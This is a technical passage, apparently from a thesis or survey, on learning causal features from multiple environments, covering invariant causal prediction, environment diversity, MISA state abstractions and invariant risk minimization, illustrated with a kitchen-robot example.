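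Each new environment removes only one spurious dimension, so with 100 spurious dimensions and 10 environments, a model that satisfies the objective can still use 91 of them. The original paper noted that representations of higher rank, which have more independent features, need fewer environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues restate the requirement as roughly d − r + d/r environments for d input dimensions and a representation of rank r. With 5 causal and 100 spurious dimensions (d = 105, r = 5), that is 121 environments, compared with 101 under the newer theorem. That theorem also proves that fewer than 101 environments fail in this case, although with nonlinear features even 101 may not be enough.

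Other methods can need far fewer environments. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) proposes one, using a similar model with d_s spurious dimensions. In this model, each environment changes how the spurious features vary together by adding an independent random matrix to their covariance. The method looks for the largest set of feature combinations whose covariances, given the label, match across a small group of environments. It keeps only those combinations and repeats the search with a new group, because a spurious combination that happens to match in one group is unlikely to match in the next.

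Each round can halve the number of spurious dimensions, so 1,024 of them take about ten rounds. Chen and colleagues describe the total as logarithmic in d_s, although their notation omits logarithmic factors in the size of each group. They also prove that invariant risk minimization can fail in this model when there are no more environments than spurious dimensions, and that ordinary training fails in some cases. In their simulation with 3 causal features, 32 spurious features and 3 to 15 environments, feature matching had the highest test accuracy.

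The small number of environments depends on strong assumptions. The random matrices disturb every spurious direction in every environment, but real kitchens may not. Chen and colleagues mention an algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments under the same assumption, but they call it extremely brittle. The causal features must also have the same distribution given the label in every environment. If one kitchen had much dirtier plates than another, matching would discard the amount of dirt along with the steam.

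### Measuring diversity

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, argue that the diversity of the environments matters more than their number. Their inputs have d dimensions, of which k form the invariant part that determines the target Y. The other d − k are spurious. The main results concern a linear Gaussian model in which the spurious part in environment e is

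X_spurious = μ_e · Y + noise.

The vector μ_e gives how strongly each spurious feature depends on the target Y in environment e. The distribution of the causal features and their relation to Y are the same in every environment.

Their measure of diversity, Δ, uses the expected value of each spurious feature given the causal ones. For each spurious feature, they take the difference between its highest and lowest expected value across environments. They square the largest of these differences, average the result over the causal features and take the square root. In the model above, with causal features of variance 1 and a total effect on Y of length 1, Δ is the largest difference between environments in any single entry of μ_e.

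Δ measures only the largest difference, so it can grow even when some directions never change. With the kitchen numbers as values of μ_e, the first two kitchens have (2, 1) and (1, 2), and Δ is 1. Adding a third kitchen at either (1, 0) or (3, 0) raises Δ to 2. Only the one at (1, 0) shows that the sum of steam and puddles can change, because the sum is 3 in the first two kitchens and in the one at (3, 0).

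Zhou and colleagues therefore add a condition on directions. They form the matrix

F = Σ (μ_e − μ_e')(μ_e − μ_e')ᵀ, summed over all pairs of environments,

and require it to have full rank, d − k. This means that the differences between environments point in enough directions to cover the whole spurious part. For the first two kitchens, F has rank 1. The third kitchen at (1, 0) raises the rank to 2, while the one at (3, 0) leaves it at 1.

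With full rank, the invariant part is the only k-dimensional subspace that passes the invariance test, apart from exact coincidences. The differences between E vectors span at most E − 1 dimensions, so full rank requires at least d − k + 1 environments, the same threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues found. Full rank is sufficient but not necessary, and fewer environments can be enough when the spurious variation has a simpler structure.

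At the other extreme, if μ_e is the same in every environment, every subspace passes the test, just as every subset does with a single Gaussian environment. Zhou and colleagues conclude that no amount of data can then identify the invariant part, but their proof covers only methods that rely on comparing environments.

Between these extremes, they derive a critical number of samples per environment:

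n* = C · k(d − k) / (E · Δ²).

Specifying a k-dimensional subspace of d dimensions takes k(d − k) values. The constant C depends on the noise and other model properties. Below half of n*, every method has a large error in the worst case. Above twice n*, some method has an average squared error that shrinks in proportion to k(d − k) / (n · E · Δ²). The result assumes that the environments vary by an amount comparable to Δ in every spurious direction. It also assumes, but does not prove, that the estimation problem is well behaved near the right answer.

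With d = 20, k = 4 and four environments, the formula gives 1,600 · C samples per environment for Δ = 0.1 and 44 · C for Δ = 0.6. Multiplying by E gives the total sample size, C · k(d − k) / Δ², which does not depend on the number of environments. Once the environments cover all the directions, adding more of the same kind only divides that total among more environments, while doubling the diversity Δ cuts the total to a quarter.

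### When the search is too slow

Even with diverse environments and enough samples, finding the invariant variables may take too long. An analyst can test all of the roughly one million subsets of 20 candidate variables, but testing every subset of 100 variables is impossible.

Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove a limit of this kind in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*. They show that, even given the exact covariances from two environments, it is NP-hard to decide whether any nonempty set of inputs has the same nonzero best weights in both. No algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time (time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size) unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem stays hard even when the correct set is identifiable. Finding the best predictor from the same covariances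 takes only routine arithmetic, so the difficulty here comes from the search for invariance.

The barrier described by Zhou and colleagues requires a stronger assumption. They start with a prediction problem where one hidden combination of a few inputs determines what can be predicted about Y. They assume that exhaustive search can find this combination from a moderate number of samples but that no polynomial-time algorithm can. In each environment, they draw fresh samples from this problem and add one spurious input, μ_e · Y plus noise, where μ_e differs between environments. The hidden combination is then the only direction that is both predictive and invariant. A polynomial-time algorithm that found it would solve the original problem and contradict the assumption. The construction needs only two environments and works even when they are highly diverse.

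Nobody has proved the premise. Zhou and colleagues motivate it with the planted clique problem, which is to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network, but they say that existing results on that problem do not imply the premise. They also show that a simpler version, in which the covariance between the inputs and Y reveals the combination, can be easy.

We also learn little from this construction about removing shortcuts. The spurious input is easy to spot because its correlation with Y changes between environments. Finding the real predictor is hard, but it would be just as hard without the spurious input. Both results concern specially constructed cases, so they don't show that typical datasets are this difficult.

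### Experiments that vary diversity

Zhou and colleagues tested their theory on synthetic data, by default with four environments and 20 features, 4 of them causal. Selection accuracy, the share of selected features that were truly causal, rose from 0.20 to 1.00 when diversity increased from 0.1 to 0.6. Choosing 4 of the 20 features at random would also give 0.20 on average, so at a diversity of 0.1 the method did no better than chance.

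Other changes helped less. Raising the number of samples from 200 to 2,000 improved accuracy from 0.70 to 1.00, reducing the number of causal features from 8 to 3 improved it from 0.73 to 1.00, and making the signal ten times stronger relative to the noise improved it from 0.75 to 0.93. These gains are not directly comparable, however. By the formula for n*, increasing diversity sixfold has the same effect as collecting 36 times as many samples, but the sample-size experiment used only ten times as many.

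Full rank would have required 17 environments for these data, but four were enough to select features perfectly. This is probably because the methods had to choose whole features and could not form combinations such as steam plus puddles. Exhaustive search reached the same accuracy as the best fast method with up to 27 times fewer samples, but the comparison covers only the fast methods tested.

They also used three image datasets. In ColoredMNIST, a digit's colour predicts its label, and diversity is how much the training environments differ in how often the colour predicts the wrong label. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and gender is the spurious feature. In Waterbirds, the task is to recognise the type of bird, and the background is spurious. The table shows accuracy on the group of images where each model did worst. GroupDRO trains for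 the worst group directly.

| Dataset | Method | Low diversity | High diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | ordinary training | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| ColoredMNIST | invariant risk minimization | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| CelebA | ordinary training | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| CelebA | invariant risk minimization | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| CelebA | GroupDRO | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Waterbirds | ordinary training | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Waterbirds | invariant risk minimization | 0.74 | 0.86 |
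| Waterbirds | GroupDRO | 0.79 | 0.87 |

For CelebA and Waterbirds, the spurious bias shared by all environments is only a proxy for diversity. This bias is strong (0.9) in the "low diversity" condition and 0 in the "high diversity" condition. High diversity therefore weakens the shortcut itself, which would help any method. Ordinary training gained more from this change than the other methods did on both datasets.

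ColoredMNIST is closer to the theory, with diversity set to 0 and 0.8. But invariant risk minimization gained 0.23 there, and ordinary training, which ignores the environment labels, gained almost as much, 0.22. Ordinary training can only have gained from a change in the pooled data, so the experiment does not isolate the benefit of comparing environments.

More samples did not make up for missing diversity. With 2,000 images and zero diversity, invariant risk minimization reached a worst-group accuracy of 0.61, compared with 0.76 for 1,000 images and a diversity of 0.4. At a diversity of 0.4, invariant risk minimization benefited from extra data. With 500 images, its overall accuracy on a changed distribution was 0.10 below that of a model that saw only grey images. With 2,000 images, the gap was 0.02.

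### Checking diversity feature by feature

An analyst can get a rough idea of diversity before training an invariant model. For each feature j, Zhou and colleagues compute its correlation with the target in every environment and take the range:

v_j = (highest correlation of feature j with Y) − (lowest correlation of feature j with Y).

A feature that predicts the target and has a small range is a candidate cause. A feature with a large range is probably spurious, and one with a small range and no correlation with the target is uninformative. If the ranges of the causal and spurious features are clearly separated, the number of samples this screening needs in the smallest environment grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

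In the three-variable example, suppose the second environment draws x3 at random from its usual distribution. The correlations of x1 and x2 with the reward stay at 0.58, while x3's correlation falls from 0.57 to 0. The range across the two environments is then 0 for x1 and x2 and 0.57 for x3, so comparing the ranges correctly identifies x3, the gauge.

The diagnostic fails if the environments disturb the causes. If the second environment instead raises the variance of x2 to 4, the ranges become 0.17 for x1, 0.24 for x2 and 0.24 for x3. Even x1 looks unstable, although the intervention did not change it, because the reward now varies more for other reasons. The diagnostic therefore suits environments that differ only superficially. When the interventions are on causes, the analyst should compare the fitted formulas instead.

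For images, Zhou and colleagues apply the same calculation to the features in the next-to-last layer of an ordinarily trained network and take the median of the ranges. Between low and high diversity, the median rose from 0.12 to 0.45 on ColoredMNIST, from 0.18 to 0.38 on CelebA and from 0.22 to 0.42 on Waterbirds. The median should be computed on an ordinarily trained network because invariant training suppresses the features it is meant to detect. During invariant training on ColoredMNIST, the median fell from 0.040 to 0.011 while worst-group accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.84.

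The median range can also hide a small number of spurious features. If three features have ranges of 0, 0 and 0.57, the median is 0, even though the environments perfectly expose the only spurious feature. Using the individual ranges is safer.

If the ranges are small, Zhou and colleagues recommend collecting more diverse environments before more samples. If they are large, the next step is to compare the sample size with n*. Since the constant C is unknown, the formula is more useful for comparing two plans than for setting a sample size. Ranges from small pilot studies need caution, because sampling error makes correlations differ even between identical environments. With 100 samples per environment, a correlation of 0.58 has a standard error of about 0.07, so four identical environments would typically show a range of about 0.14.

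## Selecting variables that are observed directly

When every input is already a meaningful variable, such as the dirt on a plate or the angle of a joint, finding the causes means choosing a subset of the inputs. Invariant causal prediction, the method of Peters and colleagues, tests these subsets one at a time.

### The procedure

The analyst picks a target, a list of candidate inputs and an error level α, often 0.05. The procedure then has four steps.

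1. For each subset of the candidates, including the empty one, fit a linear regression of the target on that subset.
2. Test whether the same weights and the same error variance fit every environment.
3. Reject the subset if the test's p-value is below α.
4. Report the variables that belong to every subset that survives.

Peters and colleagues offer two tests for the second step. Method I leaves out one environment at a time, fits the regression to the others and predicts the target in the one left out. If the subset is invariant, the squared prediction errors should be about as large as the error variance in the other environments, after an adjustment for uncertainty in the weights. An F-test checks this at level α/E, where E is the number of environments.

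Method II is faster. It fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the errors in each environment with those in the rest, using a t-test for their means and an F-test for their variances. But tests on pooled errors can miss a change in the weights, as Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026) point out in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data*.

For instance, suppose the gauge in the three-variable example has no noise. In a second environment of equal size, x2 has twice the standard deviation and the gauge shows half of x2. With x1 and x3 as inputs, the best weight on the gauge is 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second. The pooled regression uses a weight of 1.5, which gives an error variance of 1.25 in both environments, so Method II accepts the set. Method I applies the first environment's weight of 1 to the second environment, where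 the error variance is 2 instead of 1, so it rejects the set. With enough data, Method I reports x2 as a cause and Method II reports no causes.

The procedure also gives a confidence interval for each causal weight by combining the intervals from all the surviving subsets. If two surviving subsets give different estimates of a weight, the combined interval covers both.

### What the guarantee covers

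With probability at least 1 − α, every variable that the method reports is a parent of the target. This holds because the true parents form an invariant set, which a valid test keeps with probability at least 1 − α. When the test keeps that set, the intersection of all the kept sets contains only true parents.

Only one test has to be right, so the analyst doesn't need to correct for the number of subsets tested. With 20 candidates, the method can run about a million tests at the 5% level and still have at most a 5% chance of reporting a false cause. Wrongly accepting other subsets can only shorten the list of reported causes.

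The guarantee says nothing about causes that the method misses, and the output may be empty. Gu and colleagues note that this happens easily when there are too few interventions. The surviving subsets help to explain an empty output:

- If the empty set survives, the environments did not detectably change the target's distribution, and the analyst needs different interventions.
- If the survivors have no variable in common, some inputs can stand in for others, as the gauge can for x2. Intervening on one of them may settle the matter.
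- If nothing survives, at least one assumption is probably wrong.

An empty output contains no false claims, which is enough for a scientist. An agent can't use it, though, because an abstraction that keeps no variables merges every observation. A partial list is also a problem, because an agent that keeps only the reported variables assumes that none of the others are causes, when they just haven't been shown to be.

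One alternative is to use whichever surviving subset predicts best. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* describes this approach and extends it to classification. This approach keeps more useful inputs but gives up the guarantee against spurious ones. According to the paper, a subset can be invariant in all the training environments but fail in others, even with unlimited data.

### Linear MISA

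Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, Linear MISA (short for model-irrelevance state abstractions), searches for the reward's ancestors step by step. It takes stored transitions, each labeled with its environment. It runs invariant causal prediction first on the reward and then on the next value of each variable it selects, until it finds no new variables.

The pseudocode in both the paper and Lyle's thesis has an error. It skips any target that is already in the selected set, but it adds the reward's parents to that set before searching for their causes. As written, it therefore stops after the first run and returns only the parents. Keeping a separate list of the targets already searched fixes this.

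With n observed variables, each run uses an error level of α/n. The first spurious variable to enter the set must come from a run whose target is the reward or one of its true ancestors. If at least one variable is spurious, there are at most n such runs, so the probability of including a spurious variable is at most α.

The stricter significance level makes wrong subsets harder to reject. With ten variables and α = 0.05, each run uses a level of 0.005, and rejecting a given wrong subset with 80% probability takes about 70% more samples than at 0.05. Missed parents also accumulate along a causal chain. If each run independently finds all its target's parents with probability 0.9, all five runs in a chain succeed only 59% of the time.

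### Simulations and gene deletions

Peters and colleagues tested their method on random linear Gaussian models, using 1,000 datasets in each of 100 settings. The method received one block of observational data and one block with interventions, but no information about which variables the interventions affected. It kept the rate of false causes at or below 5%, while every competing method reached 40% or more in some settings.

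It was less successful at finding exactly the right parents. It did best in 23 of the 100 settings, while LiNGAM, a method that relies on non-Gaussian noise, did best in 54. Pooling different environments makes the noise look non-Gaussian, which may explain LiNGAM's success, although no theory justifies using it this way. Finding exactly the right parents matters more to an agent than to a scientist who only wants to avoid false claims.

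The second test used real data on the activity of 6,170 yeast genes. One environment consisted of 160 samples of ordinary yeast, and the other of 1,479 strains, each with one gene deleted. To predict the effect of deleting a gene, the researchers trained without that strain, then checked the prediction against it. A prediction counted as correct if the deletion moved the target gene's activity into the highest or lowest 1% of its usual range. Random guesses meet this criterion 9.2% of the time.

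Testing every subset was impossible, so they first selected ten candidate causes for each target and tested subsets of at most three, which left 176 subsets per target. They kept a target only if at least one subset fitted well, with a p-value above 0.1.

Method II produced eight predictions that the deletion strains could check, and six were correct. None of the alternative methods got more than two of its top eight right, a score that random guessing sometimes reaches. But eight is a small sample, and the result depended on the settings. Lowering the required p-value from 0.1 to 0.01 led Method II to make 21 predictions, nine of them correct.

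Two of the eight predictions failed, although the researchers had set the level so that the chance of finding any false cause in the whole dataset was 1%. Some of the assumptions probably do not hold for yeast genes, but it is also possible that the check misjudged a correct prediction.

### The experiment with a decision process

Zhang and colleagues tested Linear MISA on the random-walk version of the three-variable example. They used three training environments, each with a soft intervention on the noise of one variable. The algorithm selected x1 and x2. Zhang and colleagues then trained one linear predictor on these two variables and another on all three, and tested both in new environments that forced x3 to various values.

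The predictor with the selected variables had zero generalization error. The other predictor's error grew with the forced value of x3. Lyle measures the error as Bellman error, the mismatch between a state's predicted value and the reward plus the discounted predicted value of the next state. Both works show the growth in a graph rather than a table. In a reward prediction, for example, a weight of 0.03 on x3 would add an error of 0.3 when x3 is forced to 10 and 3 when it is forced to 100.

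This result confirms that removing a variable is safer than giving it a small weight. But the experiment is an easy test of the algorithm, because there are only eight subsets, the equations are linear, and each variable has its own intervention, as the identifiability theorem requires. Since the first run already finds every ancestor, the experiment does not test the repeated search, and the error in the pseudocode would not affect the result.

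### Searching fewer subsets

The number of subsets doubles with every added variable, so Peters and colleagues suggest three ways to reduce the work. The analyst can start with the smallest subsets and stop as soon as those accepted so far have no variable in common, because the output will then be empty. Limiting the number of causes to s reduces the number of subsets to roughly p^s for p variables. A preliminary regression can also screen out variables with no predictive value, as in the yeast study. If the screening keeps all the true causes with probability 1 − α, the probability in the final guarantee falls only to 1 − 2α.

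A greedy search, which adds one variable at a time, is much faster than an exhaustive search but can fail for reasons that more data doesn't fix. *sHAIL-Causal* (2026) compares an exhaustive search with a greedy one whose computation grows as p². With 600 samples per environment, the greedy search recovered fewer causes. More data improved the exhaustive search but not the greedy one. Backtracking and restarts didn't help the greedy search either, because they still relied on single-variable steps.

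Two causes that change in opposite directions can produce this failure. Suppose a second environment raises the average of x1 by 2.2 and lowers that of x2 by 2. With no inputs, the average error in that environment is 0.2. Adding x1 alone changes it to −2, adding x2 alone changes it to 2.2, and adding both brings it to zero. A greedy search for the error closest to zero would add an irrelevant variable before either cause, because the irrelevant variable leaves the error at 0.2.

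Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb search all the subsets without listing them. They score each subset by how much its weights and error variance differ between environments. For each variable, they then look for the lowest score among the subsets that leave it out. If that score is too high to be due to chance, every invariant subset includes the variable, so it must be a cause. Their optimization method, mixed-integer programming, discards whole groups of subsets at once and gives a limit on how far its best answer could be from the true minimum.

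Their definition of invariance matches the one behind Method I, so their contribution is the search and the statistical test. In their simulations and on data from a controlled physical system, the new test found more causes than invariant causal prediction while still limiting false ones. Its error guarantee holds only approximately, for large samples. Finding an invariant set is still NP-hard, so some problems will remain slow to solve.

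Gu and colleagues offer a faster approximation. They fit one regression to all the data and penalize each variable's weight according to how much predictions that use the variable can vary between environments. With no penalty, this is ordinary regression. A large enough penalty gives the causal weights, provided the variables have a suitably simple structure. An intermediate penalty keeps some unstable inputs, which helps if the new environment resembles the old ones. A limit on computation determines how carefully the method calculates the penalties. At the highest limit, it needs no more assumptions than an exhaustive method, but it is no longer fast.

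### Hidden causes and noisy measurements

A hidden variable that affects both an input and the target can make even the target's true parents fail the test. Suppose x = H + η and R = x + H + ε, where H is hidden and H, η and ε are independent with variance 1. The best weight on x for predicting R is 1.5, although its causal weight is 1. If a second environment raises the variance of η to 3, the best weight falls to 1.25. With enough data, the test rejects {x} because this weight changes, and it rejects the empty set, the only other subset, because the variance of R rises from 6 to 8.

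Peters and colleagues propose a weaker test for this case. A subset passes if some weights give the error the same distribution in every environment, even if the error is correlated with the inputs. In the example, R − x = H + ε has the same distribution in both environments, so the test recovers the correct weight of 1. The test requires that the environments do not change the hidden variable. It is also slow to compute, because ordinary regression no longer finds the right weights and the time for a direct search grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb cite a faster method, Causal Dantzig, which works if the whole system is linear and the interventions add independent disturbances.

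Noisy measurement can be worse, because the method may return a false cause instead of nothing. In the three-variable example, suppose the analyst measures x2 with a noise variance of 0.1, and a second environment raises the variance of x2 from 1 to 4. The best weight on the measurement rises from 0.91 to 0.98. The gauge is more accurate, so when it replaces the measurement, its best weight rises only from 0.980 to 0.995. With 10,000 samples from each environment, a test that compares weights and error variances will usually reject every subset without the gauge and accept several with it. The method then returns the gauge as the only cause. The guarantee does not apply, because no subset is exactly invariant. With far more data, the test would reject every subset and the method would return nothing.

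The weaker test also helps here, because measurement noise acts like a hidden variable. Subtracting x1 and the measurement of x2 from the reward leaves only noise, whose distribution is the same in both environments. The same is true if the gauge replaces the measurement, so the test identifies neither as a cause. Adding an environment that disturbs the gauge rules out the gauge, so only the measurement remains.

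### Nonlinear effects and changes to the target

If a relationship is curved, the straight line that fits it best can differ between environments even when the relationship itself stays the same. Suppose the reward is x² and x is normally distributed. The best straight line has a slope of 0 in an environment where x averages 0 and a slope of 2 in one where x averages 1. The linear test therefore rejects {x}, even though x is the only cause. Plotting the errors against x would reveal the curve.

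Method II extends easily to such cases, because the analyst can replace the linear regression with any flexible model and compare its errors across environments. Christina Heinze-Deml and colleagues developed tests for nonlinear relationships in 2018, and Lucas Kook and colleagues extended the method in 2025 to targets that are categories, counts or censored values. Patel uses kernel methods to compare the target's full conditional distributions, but finds that the amount of data needed then depends on estimating these distributions, not on screening the candidate variables.

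Peters and colleagues used logistic regression to predict which of 4,739 American school pupils later earned a bachelor's degree. The two environments were pupils who lived near a four-year college and pupils who lived further away. The method did not reject 1,565 of the 8,192 subsets of 13 attributes. Even so, two effects were clear from the 90% confidence intervals. A higher test score raised the chance of a degree, and having a father without a college degree lowered it. Nobody can check these results by experiment, whereas deletion strains made that possible for yeast.

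The true parents also fail the test when an environment includes an intervention on the target. To check for this, the analyst can repeat the procedure, leaving out a different environment each time. If subsets survive only when a particular environment is left out, that environment may include such an intervention. This pattern is a reason to investigate the environment, not a proof, because the test would also reject many subsets if the environment had unusually informative interventions on the causes.

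### Data that arrive in sequence

The standard tests assume independent samples, but an agent's data come from long episodes. This is less of a problem if the agent observes every relevant variable, because the noise at each step is then independent of the past given the current state. But a hidden influence that persists across steps, such as the temperature of slowly cooling water, can make successive errors similar.

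Suppose successive errors have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further step. The variance of their average is then about three times what the t-test assumes, and a test at the 5% level rejects the true parents about 26% of the time. The analyst can detect this dependence by correlating each error with the next one. Adding earlier observations as candidates may remove the correlation. If it doesn't, the analyst can compare averages over whole episodes, which are closer to independent.

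Niklas Pfister, Peter Bühlmann and Jonas Peters (2019) adapted the method to ordered data in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*. They look for subsets of variables whose relationship with the target stays constant over time, and they allow for delayed effects.

The agent's own behaviour can also affect which variables are selected. If the robot scrubs harder whenever the window is steamed, steam affects the reward through the robot's actions. A regression that leaves out the action may then select the steam, so the action must be among the inputs. *Invariant Policy Learning* (2021), by Sorawit Saengkyongam and colleagues, applies invariance to the policy itself. It looks for inputs that a policy can use and whose relationship to the reward under that policy is the same in every environment. The method is designed for contextual bandits, where each action affects only the immediate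 reward, so it does not cover an agent whose actions change later states.

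## Learning a representation from images and other raw observations

A camera in the kitchen gives the robot thousands of pixel values, none of which causes its reward. If the camera moves by a few centimetres, the same stain falls on different pixels, so selecting a subset of the pixels would not help. The robot instead has to learn an encoder, a function that turns each image into a short list of numbers called features. These features should describe the dishes and leave out the wallpaper.

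### How nonlinear MISA divides an image

Zhang and colleagues designed a second algorithm, Nonlinear MISA, for this case. It trains several neural networks together on data from at least two environments, with the aim of splitting each image into a part that all the environments share and a part specific to one of them.

- The shared encoder φ reads an observation x and outputs features that should describe the hidden state, such as the dirt on the plates.
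- Each environment e has its own encoder ψ_e, whose features hold the rest, such as the wallpaper.
- A shared dynamics model predicts the next shared features from the current ones and the action. Each environment has a second dynamics model for its own features.
- A decoder combines the two predictions into a prediction of the whole next image.
- A reward model predicts the reward from the action and the shared features before and after it.
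- A classifier reads the shared features and guesses which environment the image came from.

The loss for the shared networks has three terms:

J = J_D + α_R · J_R − α_C · H.

J_D is the squared error of the predicted image, and J_R is the squared error of the predicted reward. H is the entropy of the classifier's prediction, which is highest when the classifier assigns every environment the same probability. The constants α_R and α_C weight the last two terms. The classifier is trained for the opposite goal, to identify the environment correctly. In each round, the algorithm acts in every environment, stores the transitions, and then updates the environment-specific networks, the shared networks, and the classifier, in that order.

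The decoder needs information about the wallpaper to draw the next image, so φ would have to encode it if there were no environment-specific features ψ_e. Even with ψ_e, nothing would discourage φ from encoding the wallpaper if there were no classifier. The reward term is necessary because J_D weights all pixels equally. A stain of 20 pixels makes up 0.2% of a 100-by-100-pixel image, so a model that never learned to draw it would do only slightly worse on J_D.

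However, the loss does not force φ to keep every ancestor of the reward. Suppose φ keeps the dirt and drops the remaining soap. The reward model still works because the reward depends only on the dirt, and the image prediction still works because ψ_e can hold the soap, the dirt and the wallpaper together. The loss can therefore be minimal even though φ breaks the transition condition for a model-irrelevance abstraction. Penalizing errors in predicting the next shared features, φ(x'), would fix this problem, and a small ψ_e would make it less likely.

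The entropy term has a precise meaning if the classifier is as good as possible. With equal amounts of data from N environments, the average entropy is

H = ln N − I(φ(x); e),

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much the features reveal about the environment. H reaches its maximum, ln N, only when the features have the same distribution in every environment. This excludes one map that the family-wide definition allows, which keeps the dishes and a wallpaper colour unique to each kitchen. The colour identifies the kitchen, so the classifier would detect it.

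Some other spurious variables can remain in φ. A wall clock that runs the same way in every training kitchen doesn't help the classifier identify the environment, so φ can keep it without penalty. φ can also keep steam that covers the window half the time in both kitchens but lasts longer each time in one, because the classifier sees only a single moment. Lyle accepts that invariance in new environments is harder to guarantee here than with variable selection.

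### When hiding the environment removes useful information

The classifier can also push the encoder to discard a cause of the reward. Suppose 80% of the plates are dirty in one kitchen and 20% in the other, and the robot gets a reward of 1 for scrubbing a dirty plate and 0 for scrubbing a clean one. A classifier that sees only whether the plate is dirty can identify the kitchen correctly 80% of the time. Its entropy is then 0.50, below the maximum of ln 2 = 0.69.

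An encoder that drops the dirt gains 0.19 · α_C on the entropy term but loses 0.25 · α_R on the reward term, because the best constant guess of the reward is 0.5. The loss therefore favours dropping the dirt if α_C is more than about 1.3 times α_R. J_D does not prevent this, because ψ_e can still encode the dirt.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* makes the same objection to methods that match the distribution of features across environments. A cause may be more common in one environment than in another, and matching then removes it. In reinforcement learning, the agent itself can create such differences. Lyle notes that a policy may visit different states in different environments, particularly early in training.

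Balancing the data reduces the problem. In the example, drawing equal numbers of rewarded and unrewarded transitions from each kitchen would make dirty plates equally common in both, but it would not balance the soap, which may differ between kitchens without affecting the current reward. If the engineer can choose the starting states, it is safer to start the episodes in every kitchen from the same mix of dishes and soap.

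### The 2020 experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested nonlinear MISA on simulated robots from the DeepMind Control suite, a standard set of control problems. Both they and Lyle report the results as curves averaged over ten runs, without exact values in the text.

The first test used Cheetah Run, in which a simulated animal has to run. The networks learned to predict its movements from images with two randomly chosen background colours, and the test images had two other colours. Nonlinear MISA had a lower error with both training environments than with one, and it also did better than a single model trained on the pooled images. An agent trained with invariant risk minimization started with a much higher error, which fell slowly, and the method was sensitive to tuning.

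This case is easy for the classifier because a constant background colour identifies the environment perfectly and is unrelated to how the animal moves. With only one environment, there is nothing to classify, so training doesn't push the encoder to drop the background.

In the second test, a network learned to imitate an expert policy's actions from images taken at two camera angles, and was tested on images from a third. The expert policy had been trained on the robot's exact joint positions and velocities. The error at the third angle grew during training for every method, but more slowly for nonlinear MISA. Its shared features therefore transferred better than the alternatives, but every method remained sensitive to the camera angle.

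In the third test, a full reinforcement learning agent had to swing up the pole in a version of CartPole. The inputs were the usual state variables, an extra copy of one of them and an environment identifier. The copy was scaled by 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other and 3 in the test environment. Only the original variable had noise, with variance 0.01. Nonlinear MISA had a much smaller gap between training and test performance than the standard algorithm Soft Actor-Critic, either alone or with invariant risk minimization.

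A linear calculation shows how much the second environment should help. Suppose the original variable has variance 1, and a regression estimates it from the noisy reading and the copy. If the copy always equals the original in training, the regression puts all its weight on the copy, and its estimate is three times too large in the test environment. With equal data from the two training environments, the best weights are 0.91 on the noisy reading and 0.05 on the copy, and the test estimate is only 7% too large.

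Yet Soft Actor-Critic failed with both environments, even when the researchers removed the noise. The identifier may be part of the reason, because a nonlinear network that receives it can divide the copy by the right factor during training but has not learned a factor for a new identifier. The reported comparisons do not test this explanation, because they all include the identifier.

### Invariant risk minimization

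Invariant risk minimization avoids the problem with dirty plates because it does not require the features to have the same distribution everywhere. It requires that one prediction rule, applied to the features, be the best rule in every environment. Formally, it looks for a representation Φ and a rule w that minimize

Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), subject to w being the best rule on Φ in every environment e,

where R_e is the average loss in environment e. For squared error, the best rule is the average of the target given the features. The constraint therefore means that this average must be the same in all environments, wherever they share feature values.

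*Invariant Risk Minimization* illustrates the idea with a regression on two variables:

X1 = noise with variance σ²,

Y = X1 + noise with variance σ²,

X2 = Y + noise with variance 1.

X1 causes the target Y, and X2 is an effect of it, like a display that shows the reward with a small error. The variance σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best regression weights are:

| Inputs | Weights when σ² = 10 | Weights when σ² = 20 |
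|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X1, X2 | 0.091, 0.909 | 0.048, 0.952 |

Only the regression on X1 keeps the same weight across environments. Invariant causal prediction would still reject it, because its error variance rises from 10 to 20. Invariant risk minimization accepts it, because the average of Y given X1 doesn't change. Ordinary regression on the pooled data gives X1 a weight of 0.06 and X2 a weight of 0.94, so if X2 gets stuck at 100, the prediction is about 94 too high.

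Finding the best rule for every candidate representation would require an optimization inside another optimization. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes the rule as multiplication by w = 1 and penalizes representations for which a different multiplier would be better:

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w · Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

With squared error, the slope is 2 · E[(Φ − Y) · Φ]. For the pooled regression, it is 0.59 in the first environment and −0.59 in the second, so smaller predictions would reduce the error in the first and larger ones would reduce it in the second. For the causal weights, 1 and 0, the slope is zero in both.

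The choice of λ matters because the mean squared errors of the causal weights in the two environments add up to 30, compared with 1.9 for the pooled weights. The causal weights score better on the objective than the pooled weights only when λ exceeds about 41. As λ grows without limit, the only remaining possibilities are the causal weights and setting both weights to 0, and the causal weights have the smaller error.

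A more obvious penalty would be the distance between w and the best rule in each environment. It fails when Φ contains X2 only as a small multiple, c · X2, because the best rule then gives that term a weight that grows like 1/c. The penalty therefore grows without bound as c shrinks towards zero, so gradient descent cannot reach c = 0, even though that is the correct answer.

In simulations with ten causes and ten effects of the target, IRMv1 estimated the causal weights more accurately than ordinary regression or invariant causal prediction. Some of these simulations had hidden common causes, and some used an unknown rotation to mix the inputs.

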